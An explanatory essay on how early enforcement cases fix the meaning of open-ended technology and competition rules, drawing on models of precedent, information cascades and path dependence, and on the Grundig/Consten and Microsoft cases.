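# How Early Enforcement Cases Set Lasting Precedent for Technology Regulation

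## What an enforcement case decides, and for whom

An enforcement action is a public authority's case against a named firm or person for breaking a rule, from the opening of an investigation to a decision, settlement or court judgment. Its direct purpose is to stop or punish particular conduct, but when the rule is vague, the case also gives everyone else their best evidence of what the rule means.

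Many of the laws that regulators apply to technology firms are vague in this way. These open-ended rules use key words, such as "fair", "abuse" or "consent", that need interpretation before anyone can tell what the rules forbid. Over time, regulators, courts and firms may settle on one reading and act on it, which makes it an interpretive norm. The norm often goes back to a first case, the earliest enforcement action to apply the rule to a new kind of conduct or technology.

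How does a first case fix the meaning of a rule, sometimes for decades and for firms that had no part in it? And should regulators choose their first cases deliberately, given that complaints, leaks and chance often determine which cases come first?

### Why legislators leave the words open

When the US Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914, it told the agency to prevent "unfair methods of competition". A Senate committee considered listing the unfair practices but decided against it because, after writing twenty into the law, "it would be quite possible to invent others". The US Supreme Court quoted that reason in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972). A House of Representatives report also found "no limit to human inventiveness in this field". The problem is worse for legislators who write rules for fast-moving technology, because a list they draft this year will miss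 next year's products.

European competition law rests on a similarly open word. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) forbids a firm with a dominant market position to abuse it. The European Commission's factsheet *Antitrust procedures in abuse of dominance* (2021) explains that dominance itself is legal and gives only examples of abuse, such as pricing at a loss or refusing to supply something that rivals cannot do without. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It requires firms to process personal data "fairly", and any consent they rely on must be "freely given". How an authority interprets "freely given" largely determines whether someone who has to click "agree" before opening an account has consented freely.

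The best-known open term in US securities law is "investment contract". The Securities Act of 1933 requires sellers to register securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it counts investment contracts as securities without defining the phrase. In the early 1940s a Florida company was selling narrow strips of citrus grove, mostly to people from out of state, along with contracts under which a sister company tended the trees and sold the fruit. The SEC sued and lost in both lower courts. In *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946) the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them, holding that an investment contract exists when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits solely from the efforts of others. State courts had already given the phrase that meaning under older state laws, and the Court reasoned that Congress had adopted it. The Court called this test "a flexible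 rather than a static principle", and the Justice Department was still quoting that line decades later in its *SEC v. Edwards* brief.

### Writing a rule or bringing a case

An authority can specify what an open-ended rule requires in two ways. In rulemaking, it publishes a general text, usually after inviting comments, that applies to everyone from then on. In adjudication, it decides a dispute with one party, and its reasons for the decision supply the standard.

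US law mostly lets an agency choose whether to set policy by general rule or by deciding individual cases. The leading authority is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). Managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the SEC was reviewing plans to reorganise the company. No rule forbade the purchases and the SEC found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers profit from them. The managers argued that the SEC could at most write a rule for the future. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It said that agencies should fill gaps by general rule as far as possible, but that some problems cannot be foreseen, and an agency may have too little experience of others to turn a tentative judgment into a hard rule. The Court also held that retroactivity alone did not invalidate the SEC's order, because "every case of first impression has a retroactive effect", and that a court must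 weigh that harm against the harm of letting the conduct stand.

Lawson and Postell (2024) dispute this. They argue that the conventional account is too broad a reading of *Chenery*, and that constitutional doubts justify a presumption against agencies making law through individual cases. The political version of this complaint, "regulation by enforcement", became prominent when the SEC turned to crypto.

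Antonin Scalia described the practical trade-off between rulemaking and adjudication before that dispute, in *Back to Basics*, an article he published in 1981 as a law professor. Rulemaking lets people adjust their conduct in advance and gives everyone a chance to be heard, while an adjudication between an agency and one firm can set a standard for another firm that never had a hearing. But Scalia also saw drawbacks in rules. Officials can stretch a statute further when they declare a practice unlawful only from now on than they would dare to if they had to say it had been illegal all along. They also have to decide without a concrete set of facts to test their ideas. And a rule cannot reach the inventor of a new stock fraud until the rule has been written.

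Scalia predicted that agencies would gradually return to bringing cases as courts, Congress and the White House added procedural requirements to rulemaking. The FTC's position partly supports this. Before it can write a rule against an unfair or deceptive practice, it must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent and hold hearings with some cross-examination, according to the overview of its powers (FTC, 2025). To open a case against one firm, it needs only "reason to believe" that the firm is breaking the law.

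General guidance often comes only after the cases. The EU's ban on abuse of dominance dates from the Treaty of Rome of 1957, but the Commission adopted its first guidelines on exclusionary abuses, those that shut out competitors, on 3 September 2026. The European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026) cites the rulings of the EU courts and the Commission's own experience as their basis. Until then, businesses, national authorities and courts had to piece the standard together themselves, as Abbott's *Competing Too Well* (2026) notes. The Commission held the guidelines back until the Court of Justice had ruled on its case over Google's Android operating system, according to Clifford Chance's *Google Android* (2026). The guidelines bind only the Commission, according to the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of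 abuse* (2026), though national courts and authorities may take guidance from them.

### From complaint to appeal

Who brings a case, and who can overturn it, differs from field to field.

| Field | Who brings the case | Who reviews the result |
|---|---|---|
| EU competition law | European Commission; national competition authorities | For Commission decisions, the General Court, then the Court of Justice on questions of law; for national decisions, national courts |
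| US competition and consumer protection law | FTC; for competition, also the Justice Department | For cases inside the FTC, the full Commission, then a federal court of appeals and the Supreme Court; other cases start in federal court |
| EU data protection law | National data protection authorities, one of which takes the lead in cross-border cases | National courts, which can put questions to the Court of Justice |
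| US securities law | SEC | For cases inside the SEC, the full Commission, then a federal court of appeals and the Supreme Court; other cases start in federal court |

The EU's AI Act has since added its own enforcement powers. In 2024, the US Supreme Court limited the SEC's freedom to keep cases in-house, holding in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that defendants have a right to a jury if the agency seeks civil penalties for fraud.

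Despite these differences, the stages are much alike. A case begins with a complaint, a tip or an official's own initiative. A cartel case can also begin with a confession, since a member may report the cartel in return for leniency. The European Commission's *Procedures in Article 101 Investigations* lists that route first. The SEC draws on market surveillance, investors' tips and press reports, according to its *How Investigations Work* (2013). Opening a case determines which firm and which conduct the authority will look at, and so which facts any later interpretation will have to fit, but it does not change the law.

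The agency then gathers information. The Commission can demand documents, search offices and seal them overnight. The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which may require written answers as well as documents. The SEC's staff start with informal inquiries and need a formal order before they can compel anyone to testify. This stage builds the factual record, usually out of public view in the US, and often ends without a finding. Heim (2021), in *The Curious Case of the European Commission's Missing Antitrust Jurisprudence*, found that over about twenty years the Commission closed 20% of its Article 102 investigations without any finding, in some cases after it had set out formal charges. The opening of a case is therefore weak evidence of what a rule means, even when the firm is famous.

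If the authority continues, it puts its charges in writing, in a statement of objections in the EU or a complaint in the US. This is the first time the authority commits itself to a theory of which rule the conduct breaks and why. The theory is still provisional. In the EU, the firm may see the Commission's file, reply in writing and ask for an oral hearing, and the Commission sometimes drops part of its case afterwards.

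Then the authority decides or settles. A prohibition decision in the EU finds an infringement, can order the firm to stop and can carry a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover. The reasons matter as much as the outcome, because a US court will uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency itself gave. In *Sperry & Hutchinson*, the FTC had ordered the largest trading-stamp company in the country to stop suppressing businesses that exchanged its stamps, as a remedy for restraint of trade. Before the Supreme Court, its lawyers instead defended the order on the ground of unfairness to consumers. The justices agreed that the FTC could ban practices that were unfair to consumers even if they broke no antitrust law, but refused to uphold the order because the FTC's own opinion had not rested on that ground. The agency lost its order, but later cases could use the broad reading of "unfair".

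Settling a case is quick, but it leaves the meaning of the rule unchanged, at least formally. In the EU, a firm can offer commitments, which the Commission makes legally binding without establishing an infringement. In the US, a firm can sign a consent order without admitting liability, and in an FTC case it gives up its right to judicial review. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, complained in 2015 that settlements could not develop the case law and that only judges could, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Has the Commission Kicked Its Addiction to Commitments Decisions* (2016).

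An appeal can overturn an interpretation of the law that everyone had begun to rely on, or make it permanent. Appeals are slow. The Commission decided the Android case in 2018, the General Court largely confirmed the decision in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2026. *Mapping Reversals* (Schrepel, 2025) covers the competition decisions first issued under Vestager, whose term ended in November 2024. The EU courts overturned, at least in part, 27.47% of those that reached them. They overturned only one decision on abuse of dominance, though, so a Commission interpretation of Article 102 was much more likely to survive than the overall figure suggests.

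### Whom the result binds

Every final order binds the parties. Its effect on others depends on who made the decision. US courts must follow the earlier rulings of the courts above them, a rule known as binding precedent. A Supreme Court reading of a federal statute binds every court in the country. A federal court of appeals binds the trial courts in its region, and a trial judge's ruling binds no other court. So if a firm loses at trial and does not appeal, the next defendant can still contest the same legal question.

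Agency decisions do not normally bind outsiders, but some FTC decisions are an exception. If the FTC finds a practice unfair or deceptive after a contested hearing and issues a final order, it can later seek civil penalties from other firms that engage in the same practice, if they actually knew the practice was unlawful. FTC staff usually establish that knowledge by sending firms a copy or summary of the decision. Consent orders do not have this effect, so a firm that settles avoids a trial and also spares its competitors the risk of these penalties.

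In the EU, a Commission decision against one dominant firm does not oblige the Commission or any court to reach the same result against another. National courts may not contradict the Commission about the conduct it has ruled on, but a new defendant can argue the law afresh. A new defendant can do the same after a data protection authority's decision under the GDPR. When national authorities disagree over a cross-border case, their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, can issue a binding decision, and the lead authority must then adopt its final decision within a month, as the National Law Review explains. The board's decision settles only that case. Until recently, a firm that objected had to go through its national courts. WhatsApp tried to challenge the board directly, and on 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice sent its case back to the General Court, according to LexisNexis'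 *CJEU and General Court data protection case tracker*.

Rulings of the Court of Justice have a different effect, although accounts of their exact force vary. Many answer questions that a national court has referred during a case. The European Parliament's *Preliminary reference procedure* states that the EU has no common-law doctrine of binding precedent, so strictly speaking such answers bind only the courts handling that dispute, while other courts "should take them into account". The Court's president, Lenaerts (2026), goes further in *A Constructive Dialogue*, holding that an answer has authority in every case where the same provision applies, before the courts of any member state.

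In practice, the Court of Justice's reading of a term such as "abuse" or "consent" is law for firms across the EU. A national court of last instance that doubts how to read an EU provision must ask the Court of Justice, and if it fails to do so, its state may be liable for a breach of EU law. National courts do sometimes defy the Court of Justice openly. In June 2021 Romania's Constitutional Court refused to give effect to a ruling that the Court of Justice had delivered three weeks earlier. The Court of Justice responded in 2022 that no constitutional court may do this, and that ordinary judges must remain free to apply its rulings.

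Most first cases end in an agency decision or a settlement that nobody outside the case has a duty to follow. Many still become practical precedent, because firms, lawyers and officials copy them as the best available guide to what the authority will do next. In 2023 the SEC brought enforcement actions against two sellers of NFTs, digital tokens that in these cases involved artworks, and treated the tokens as unregistered securities. Lee (2024), in *The Original Public Meaning of Investment Contract*, calls the actions "nonprecedential" and faults the SEC for giving the public no other guidance on the subject. An artist planning to sell similar tokens that year had no duty to follow the two actions, but they were the only guidance available from the agency.

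## Why the first decision weighs more than the tenth

A first case guides people partly because they have nothing else to go on. That advantage should shrink as more decisions arrive, but it can last because changing an existing rule takes effort, later decision-makers copy earlier ones, and laws, contracts and business systems develop around the first rule. Research on these effects mostly covers American appeal judges, but regulators probably face similar pressures when they consider departing from an old decision.

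### The cost of changing a rule

*The Evolution of Precedent* (2005), by the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, assumes that judges have different biases and that changing a precedent burdens a judge with more facts to look into, more to write, colleagues to win over and a risk of criticism. A judge will therefore change a rule only if their dislike of it exceeds that burden, which the paper calls k.

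Their example is a dog bite. Suppose the only dogs are golden retrievers, which are peaceful, and pit bulls, which are dangerous. The best rule would make pit bull owners pay for every bite and retriever owners pay only for unprovoked ones. In the first court case, a retriever has bitten a man who did nothing to it, so nobody raises provocation. The judge happens to dislike dogs and rules that owners always pay.

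The judges most likely to revise a first rule are the ones with the most extreme views. Some time after the first case, a retriever bites a man who kicked it. A judge who shares the first judge's dislike of dogs leaves the rule alone. A judge who wants the best rule would excuse only the owners of provoked retrievers. A judge who loves dogs would excuse the owners of all provoked dogs, including pit bulls, which could do more harm than the original mistake. Because changing a rule takes effort, the judge who wants the best rule may not bother for a small gain, while the dog lover cares enough to act.

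Some made-up numbers illustrate how much the burden of changing a rule protects it. Each possible rule has a place on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how aggressive a dog must be before its owner has to pay. Judges' ideal rules are spread evenly along the scale, a judge's dislike of a rule equals the squared distance between the rule and her ideal, and the burden of changing the rule is 0.09. Since 0.3 squared is 0.09, a judge changes the rule only when it is more than 0.3 away from her ideal. If the first judge sets the rule at 0.8, every later judge with an ideal between 0.5 and 1 leaves it alone, which is half of all later judges. A judge whose ideal is 0.6 would have set the rule at 0.6 if she had come first, but if she comes tenth and the rule is still 0.8, she applies it.

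Each later judge has an even chance of leaving the rule alone, so the chance that four in a row do is only one in sixteen. In such a model, a first rule lasts mainly when the judges more or less agree. If all their ideals lay between 0.6 and 0.9, for example, nobody would overrule a rule at 0.8. In *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (2007), Gennaioli and Shleifer find the same pattern with judges who are neutral, favour owners or favour victims. With mild disagreement, the first rule stays forever. With more, the rule switches back and forth between those the two biased types prefer, unless a neutral judge wrote the first one. With strong disagreement, neutral judges also overrule and the rule never settles. (Judges in the 2007 model overrule when the squared distance reaches twice k, so the 0.09 above corresponds to a k of 0.045.)

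Gennaioli and Shleifer argue that litigants appeal when they expect a sympathetic court, which exposes good rules to challenge as well as bad ones. They were replying to an older argument that bad rules attract more lawsuits and so get replaced. There is some evidence that judge-made law can fail to settle. In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer followed 465 state appeal rulings between 1970 and 2005 on the economic loss rule in construction disputes, which limits lawsuits over purely financial harm. The law did not stabilize, and it evolved differently in different states.

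Judges overrule precedents less often than they distinguish them, though. When they distinguish, they accept the earlier ruling but limit it by pointing to a fact that makes the new case different. Gennaioli and Shleifer are much more optimistic about this kind of change. In the version of their model in *The Evolution of Common Law* (2006), the first rule considers only the dog's temperament and overlooks where the bite happened. A later judge has to accept that rule, but can add that owners should leash even a gentle dog on a playground, or that they needn't leash even a fierce one in a forest. Whatever the judge's bias, the rule now takes account of a fact it used to ignore, so it sorts cases more accurately. On average, over all the judges who might write and revise the rule, this gain outweighs the bias. In the 2007 version, Gennaioli and Shleifer call this result the Cardozo theorem,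 after the judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1921 that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another".

The result is an average, so particular rules can still get worse, and it depends on the details of the model. In the 2005 draft, distinguishing made the law worse on average when the law was hard to change and judges were extremely polarised, because only the extremists bothered to change it. By 2006, the model showed an improvement on average even with extremely biased judges.

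The 2005 draft also finds that a moderate first rule constrains later biased judges more than an extreme one. If the first rule sits at A on the scale and a biased judge later distinguishes it, the expected harm is A² + (1 − A)² times what it would have been had that judge written the rule from scratch. A first rule in the middle of the scale halves the harm, one at 0.8 cuts it to 68%, and one at 0 or 1 doesn't reduce it at all. For example, if the first judge made every owner liable, a later judge who favors dog owners can hold that any provocation, however slight, removes liability, which leaves very little of the old rule. If an authority opens with the most sweeping interpretation available, later decisions may weaken it more easily than they would a moderate one.

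### Copying earlier decisions

Judges facing a new question often have to figure out the answer, rather than already knowing what they want as they do in these models. Another court's ruling is then useful evidence, even if it isn't binding. In *Stampede to Judgment*, Daughety and Reinganum (1999) model appeal courts that are trying to work out how a supreme court would interpret the law. Each court has some information of its own and can see what other courts decided. As the rulings accumulate, courts rely more on them and less on their own information, and they can all end up following an early mistake.

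A standard textbook model of copying, simpler than Daughety and Reinganum's, illustrates how this happens. Suppose that each court's own view of a question is right 70% of the time, and that courts see only which way earlier courts ruled. The first court follows its own view. The second does too, because if it disagrees with the first ruling, the evidence is evenly balanced. If the two rulings conflict, they cancel out and the third court is in the same position as the first. If they match, the third court should join them even if its own view points the other way, because two views outweigh one. Later courts then learn nothing about the third court's own view from its ruling, so the fourth court and every court after it are in the same position as the third.

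Suppose each court is right 70% of the time on its own, and later courts copy the first two if they agree. The first two are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they split, and the process restarts with the next two. The courts therefore eventually lock in the wrong answer with probability 0.09/0.58, or about 16%. Copying is still sensible for each court, because it would be wrong 30% of the time on its own. But if eleven courts each voted independently, the majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

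By the same arithmetic, the chance of a wrong consensus is about 5% if the first court is right and about 41% if it is wrong. The tenth court copies earlier rulings in most sequences. It relies on its own view only if the first four pairs of courts have all split, which happens about 3% of the time.

In a cascade, later rulings add no new information once two rulings match. This weakens a hopeful comparison that Talley describes in *Precedential Cascades*. Early law-and-economics scholars thought that precedent might work like a market, in which prices combine pieces of information that no single person has.

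Although courts publish their reasons, a later court may not be able to tell how confident an earlier one was. Taboni (2025) argues in *The Path of Law* that judges write the opinion after choosing the result, so it may not be a full account of what they knew. Later courts also do not always engage with the reasons. The Bloomberg Law opinion piece *Judges Should Avoid Herd Mentality and a Default to Precedent* complains that, in a series of disputes over whether insurers must pay when nothing is visibly broken, courts followed the early rulings by citing how many there were.

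Taboni also ran the best recent test of whether courts copy earlier rulings. He collected 239 questions about criminal law, searches and free speech that were new to the US federal courts of appeals, and the 1,326 rulings in which a court settled one of them for its own region. These courts do not bind one another, yet they agreed on almost two-thirds of the questions. The second court disagreed with the first on about one question in five. When the first six courts agreed, the chance that the seventh would disagree was below 5%.

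That decline could simply mean that hard questions split courts early, leaving only easy ones. It is harder to explain in this way a second finding, that when exactly one court dissented, it tended to be an early one. If courts decided independently, the lone dissent would be equally likely anywhere in the order. Taboni also found that courts were more likely to agree with later rulings than with the first. A single ruling is fairly weak evidence, so the second decision may matter almost as much as the first.

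Courts were also more likely to agree with an earlier court at the other end of the political spectrum when it had ruled against its own leanings, and less likely when it had ruled in line with them. Between a typical liberal panel and a typical conservative one, this changed the probability of a split by about 10 percentage points.

A higher court could correct a mistaken consensus, but Daughety and Reinganum note that higher courts rarely review rulings that agree. The US Supreme Court has chosen its own cases since the Judiciary Act of 1925 (Hardiman, *Notre Dame Law Review*, 2026). It decided 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), while the courts of appeals decide over 40,000 cases a year. The Supreme Court is more likely to take a case when those courts disagree.

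The Supreme Court sometimes steps in even when the appeals courts agree. Daughety and Reinganum give the example of a law that six appeals courts had upheld before the Supreme Court found a basic provision of it unconstitutional. A dispute over retired coal miners' health benefits fits that description. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Chater* (1997), Judge Selya called a company's constitutional arguments against the benefits law "retreads" that courts in five other regions had already rejected, and his court rejected them too. The Supreme Court ruled for the company in June 1998, according to the O'Connor Institute's *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel*. The six courts may have copied one another, but they may also have reached the same view independently.

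### What grows up around a first ruling

Path dependence means that the order of past decisions affects which later outcomes remain likely. In *Path Dependence in the Law*, Oona Hathaway looks at the legal system as a whole and finds three kinds of path dependence in judge-made law.

One reason is increasing returns, where each decision makes the next more likely to go the same way. Suppose an urn holds one red and one blue ball, standing for two readings of a word like "fair". A ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour, and the process repeats. If the first draw is red, the expected long-run share of red balls is two-thirds, and if it is blue, one-third. The first draw therefore shifts the expected share by about 33 percentage points. By the tenth draw the urn holds eleven balls, and that draw shifts the expected share by only about 8 points.

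In the evolutionary kind of path dependence that Hathaway describes, the law stays much the same for long periods and then changes in a burst, but existing law limits what the change can be.

Sequencing bears most directly on first cases because the outcome depends on the order in which competing options come up. Suppose three judges must choose among readings A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the first case sets A against B, A wins, and then loses to C in a later case. If the first case sets B against C, B wins, and then loses to A. The judges' views are the same in both sequences, but the first case determines whether C or A becomes the final rule. If the judges treat the first ruling as binding and never hear the later contest, the first winner stays.

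Firms' spending on compliance also makes a first decision harder to change. After the decision, they rewrite contracts, redesign screens, retrain staff and buy software. A different rule would mean paying for such changes again, so a firm that has already complied may defend a rule it once opposed. The money already spent is a sunk cost, which the firm cannot recover under any rule, so it is not in itself a reason to prefer the existing one.

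American courts count people's reliance on a precedent as a reason to keep it. Kozel (2013), in *Precedent and Reliance*, asks why they should. Courts have made clear that precedents can change, so perhaps people who relied on one without guarding against a change have no claim to protection.

The evidence that compliance spending keeps rules in place comes mostly from analogies. An economic history encyclopedia's entry on *Path Dependence* uses the example of railways. None of the original equipment built for the standard gauge in the early nineteenth century is still in use, so sunk costs alone cannot explain why the gauge survives. It survives because wheels have to fit the track, and railways almost never replace all their wheels and track at once. Corporate contracts are a closer parallel. Kahan and Klausner (1996), in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, attribute standard terms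 partly to learning and to network effects, in which a term becomes more useful as more firms use it, and partly to cognitive biases and the interests of the people who draft the contracts. Compliance templates probably spread in a similar way. But neither source measures what firms spent to follow a regulator's first decision, or whether that spending made the decision harder to reverse.

### When a first case should not last

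If a first ruling lasts because it is hard to change, it is at risk when later decision-makers strongly disagree with it or when changing it becomes easier. In the dog-bite illustration, cutting the cost of change from 0.09 to 0.01 reduces the share of later judges who would keep the rule at 0.8 from half to a fifth. An authority whose leadership changes with each election faces the first risk, and one that can drop an old position without much explanation faces the second.

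New kinds of facts can weaken a first decision more slowly. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's 2005 model, distinguishing cases eventually produces a settled rule, but only if the number of relevant facts is finite, which they treat as much the same as the nature of the transactions not changing. Technology regulation fits that assumption poorly. A first case about one product may remain the rule for that product while later cases gradually narrow its reach elsewhere.

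A consensus that rests on copying is fragile because it reflects little information. If the first two courts in the 70% example agreed, the tenth court sees nine matching rulings, but seven of them are copies. If the tenth court disagrees and its own view is right at least 85% of the time, it should rule against all nine. A long run of agreement can therefore end when a court has a fuller factual record or better technical evidence, when a higher court takes up the question, or when a court with very different politics gives the earlier rulings less weight.

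Early rulings may also lose influence as later ones accumulate. Lindquist and Cross, in the *NYU Law Review*, examined over 700 appeal rulings on the phrase "under color of" state law in a US civil rights law, from the thirty years after the Supreme Court made it easier to sue under that law in 1961. The influence of precedent held steady or grew at first, then fell as the number of earlier decisions kept rising. By contrast, *When Common Law Ages* (2024) reports that US judges have come to rely more on precedent, partly because case law has grown much faster than the population. The two findings may be compatible, since a judge with hundreds of precedents to choose from can cite more of them and still be less constrained by any one.

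Path dependence protects a ruling only once other things depend on it. Bell, in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, argues that how far the law can change depends on how many other parts of it rest on a particular approach. A first decision that is still under appeal, and that firms have not yet paid to follow, has little of this protection. It can also lose the protection when firms replace the systems they built to comply, unless their contracts, software and audit checklists have to be compatible with one another. Even a well-protected ruling may deserve reconsideration. Hathaway concludes that, other things being equal, courts should consider following precedent less strictly where they expect path dependence to be especially harmful.

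## Court rulings: how competition law's first cases became doctrine

A first decision is much more secure once a top court upholds it. The judges' reasons show which facts mattered, so firms outside the case can tell whether the decision applies to them. Judges may also narrow the decision before upholding it. In European competition law, this process began with a dispute over German radios.

### The Grundig contract

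In April 1957 the West German electronics maker Grundig gave a French company, Consten, the sole right to sell its radios, tape recorders, dictaphones and televisions in France. Consten agreed to buy minimum quantities, order in advance, run a repair workshop, honour guarantees and stock no competing brands. Grundig agreed to supply nobody else in France. It had already forbidden its German wholesalers and its distributors in other countries to sell outside their own territories (Roemer, 1966, *Opinion of Mr Roemer*). Karl Roemer was the case's advocate general, who advises the Court of Justice on how to rule before the judges decide.

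Grundig used a second trademark to keep out any goods that its other restrictions failed to stop. In 1956 the Dutch Supreme Court had held that Grundig's Dutch distributor could not use the Grundig name to block genuine Grundig products that other dealers imported. Grundig responded by putting another mark, GINT, on every appliance and letting each foreign distributor register it as its own. Consten registered GINT in France in October 1957, which gave it grounds to sue importers of genuine goods. Ebb (1967), in *The Grundig-Consten Case Revisited*, calls this arrangement a "somewhat elaborate circumvention".

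From 1961 a Paris company called UNEF bought Grundig goods from German wholesalers and sold them to French shops for less than Consten charged. Consten sued for unfair competition and won. UNEF complained to the European Commission in March 1962, and on 26 January 1963 the Paris Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in Consten's favour, finding that the lower court should have waited for the Commission's decision. Three days later Grundig notified its contracts to the Commission "as a precaution".

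The Treaty article at issue, now Article 101 TFEU, bans agreements between firms that may affect trade between member states and have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect". An agreement can escape the ban if, among other conditions, it improves production or distribution and contains only the restrictions needed for that improvement. In September 1964 the Commission found that the contract and the GINT arrangement broke the ban. It refused an exemption because it thought good distribution did not require a sealed French market. It also noted that Grundig goods cost about 20% more in France than in Germany, after deducting duties and taxes. The European Commission's *Decisions Art. 81/82 (ex 85/86)* lists five decisions for that year, and this is the only one that found an infringement.

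### Object or effect

Grundig and Consten appealed, in what Roemer called the first challenge to a Commission decision applying the cartel rules to an individual case. West Germany and Italy backed the companies, while UNEF and a Strasbourg dealer whom Consten had also sued backed the Commission. *Consten and Grundig and the Inception of an EU Competition Law* (Bacharis, 2021) examines the 2,500-page case file in the EU's archives. The judge who prepared the case counted 31 complaints, and the parties had submitted long tables of margins, prices and overheads.

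The companies wanted the Court to consider how their contract had affected the market. A distributor that launches a foreign brand pays for advertising, stock and repairs, and another importer that pays for none of this can undercut it. If no distributor will take that risk, the brand may never reach the country. A contract that stops dealers from competing with each other to sell Grundig radios could therefore increase competition between Grundig and other brands.

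Roemer largely agreed. He wanted the Commission to compare the market under the contract with the market that would have existed without the contract. France had only liberalised its import trade in 1960 and 1961, so Grundig might have needed a protected distributor to enter the French market. Grundig had about 17% of the French market for tape recorders and dictaphones, and the Commission had not investigated its share of any other product. Roemer recommended that the Court annul the finding of an infringement.

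In *Grundig v Consten*, decided in July 1966, the European Court of Justice held that "there is no need to take account of the concrete effects" of an agreement whose object is to restrict competition. Grundig's contract with Consten aimed to isolate the French market. The Court reasoned that a treaty meant to abolish barriers between states could not let companies rebuild them, even if the contract increased trade between France and Germany. It also made one economic argument, that competition between producers weakens as each brand becomes more distinctive to consumers, so competition between dealers in the same brand matters more.

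The Court also rejected the companies' arguments for a narrower ban. They argued that it covered only agreements between competitors, but the Court found no such distinction in the Treaty. They also argued that Consten was merely using a trademark right under French law. The Court let Consten keep the trademark but did not let it use the mark to block imports of genuine goods.

Consten and Grundig won one point. The Commission had condemned their whole contract, including clauses it had never discussed, and the Court annulled that part of the decision. It found only the clauses that sealed off France unlawful and ordered each side to pay its own costs. The Commission's partial defeat probably made the ruling easier to use. Two weeks earlier, in *Société Technique Minière*, the Court had held that exclusive distribution does not normally break the ban on anticompetitive agreements if other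 dealers can still import the goods. Together, the two judgments showed lawyers that appointing a sole distributor was usually acceptable but sealing off a national market was not. Lawyers could check a contract for this by reading it carefully, without a market study.

Bacharis concludes from the file that the judges knew the economic argument and deliberately rejected it, partly for legal certainty. It may also have helped the decision survive that it was the Commission's first important one. Bacharis cites the historian Laurent Warlouzet's view that the German government supported Grundig but hesitated to see the decision overturned because that would damage European integration.

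### From one contract to thousands

Before the judgment, many businesses believed that the ban did not cover exclusive distribution agreements, but they notified the Commission of them anyway because a 1962 regulation made notification the way to obtain clearance or an exemption. Bacharis cites a count of 20,000 such agreements, about 6,000 of them with problematic clauses. Ebb puts the total at 35,000, and Time magazine reported that the ruling might affect more than 30,000. The notification rule had already created the backlog before the judgment, although Bacharis writes that the judgment contributed to it. The judgment gave the Commission a way to sort the agreements.

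In August 1966, the month after the judgment, the Commission proposed a block exemption, a regulation that exempts a whole class of agreements. It said it now had enough experience, "particularly on the basis of individual decisions". Regulation 67/67, adopted in March 1967, exempted ordinary exclusive dealing contracts but not those with restrictions like Grundig's. Most companies with a foreign distributor could now check their contract against the regulation instead of waiting for an individual decision.

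It is unclear whether the Commission brought the case to get this power. According to a 1964 article cited by Bacharis, the responsible commissioner, Hans von der Groeben, hinted that the Commission had issued the decision to push harder for a block exemption. The dates fit, since the Commission had asked the member states' governments for the authority by April 1964, issued its decision in September, and received the authority in March 1965. But the hint is second-hand, and the Commission had other reasons to decide, because UNEF had complained and a French court was waiting for the answer. The Commission may not have started the case for this purpose and may only later have found it useful.

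American courts eventually settled on the approach that the European judges declined to take. In *White Motor* (1963), which Roemer cited, the US Supreme Court refused to condemn exclusive sales territories without a trial on their actual impact. In *Schwinn* (1967), it banned some territorial restrictions outright. Ten years later, in *Sylvania*, it overruled *Schwinn* because such restrictions can make distribution more efficient.

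The European rule against sealing off national markets has lasted far longer than the American ban. The European judges had tied their rule to the Treaty's aim of uniting separate countries into one market, which evidence about efficiency could not refute. The American ban had no such aim, so it was vulnerable when economists changed their minds about distribution contracts. Elsewhere the economic approach has gained ground. The Commission has paid more attention to consumer welfare since the 1990s, and one scholar whom Bacharis cites doubts that it would repeat the reasoning of 1964. But another, Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, finds that it has not changed its view of agreements meant to divide national markets.

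### A test for monopolists

The US Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to "monopolize" a market, a word as open to interpretation as "abuse". In 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states accused Microsoft of doing so. Windows ran on more than 95% of personal computers with Intel-compatible processors. It was hard to displace because most users wanted the system with the most programs, and most developers wrote for the system with the most users.

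A web browser could have broken that circle. If developers wrote programs that ran inside Netscape's Navigator browser, the programs would work on any computer with Navigator, and customers would no longer need Windows. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2001), rejected Microsoft's argument that it was contradictory to call Navigator a threat while leaving browsers out of the market in which Microsoft had its monopoly. Browsers could not yet replace Windows, but the court held that the Sherman Act also protects developing threats to a monopoly. The court also rejected Microsoft's argument that software changes so quickly that a large market share proves little, and that the government therefore needed direct proof of Microsoft's power.

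The court then set out a test for a monopolist's conduct, which it drew from "a century of case law". The government has to show that the conduct harms competition itself, and thereby consumers, rather than just a rival. If it does, the company may offer a justification, for example that the conduct makes its product more efficient or more attractive. The government must then rebut the justification or prove that the harm outweighs the benefit. The company's intentions count only as evidence of the likely effects.

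Microsoft's Windows licenses barred computer makers from removing the icon of its own browser, Internet Explorer. Many manufacturers would not install a second browser beside it, because novices who saw two icons might call the support line, and those calls were expensive. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the restriction kept the rival browser Navigator off many new machines and so protected the Windows monopoly. It reached the same conclusion about a ban on changing what a new computer displays when its owner first turns it on.

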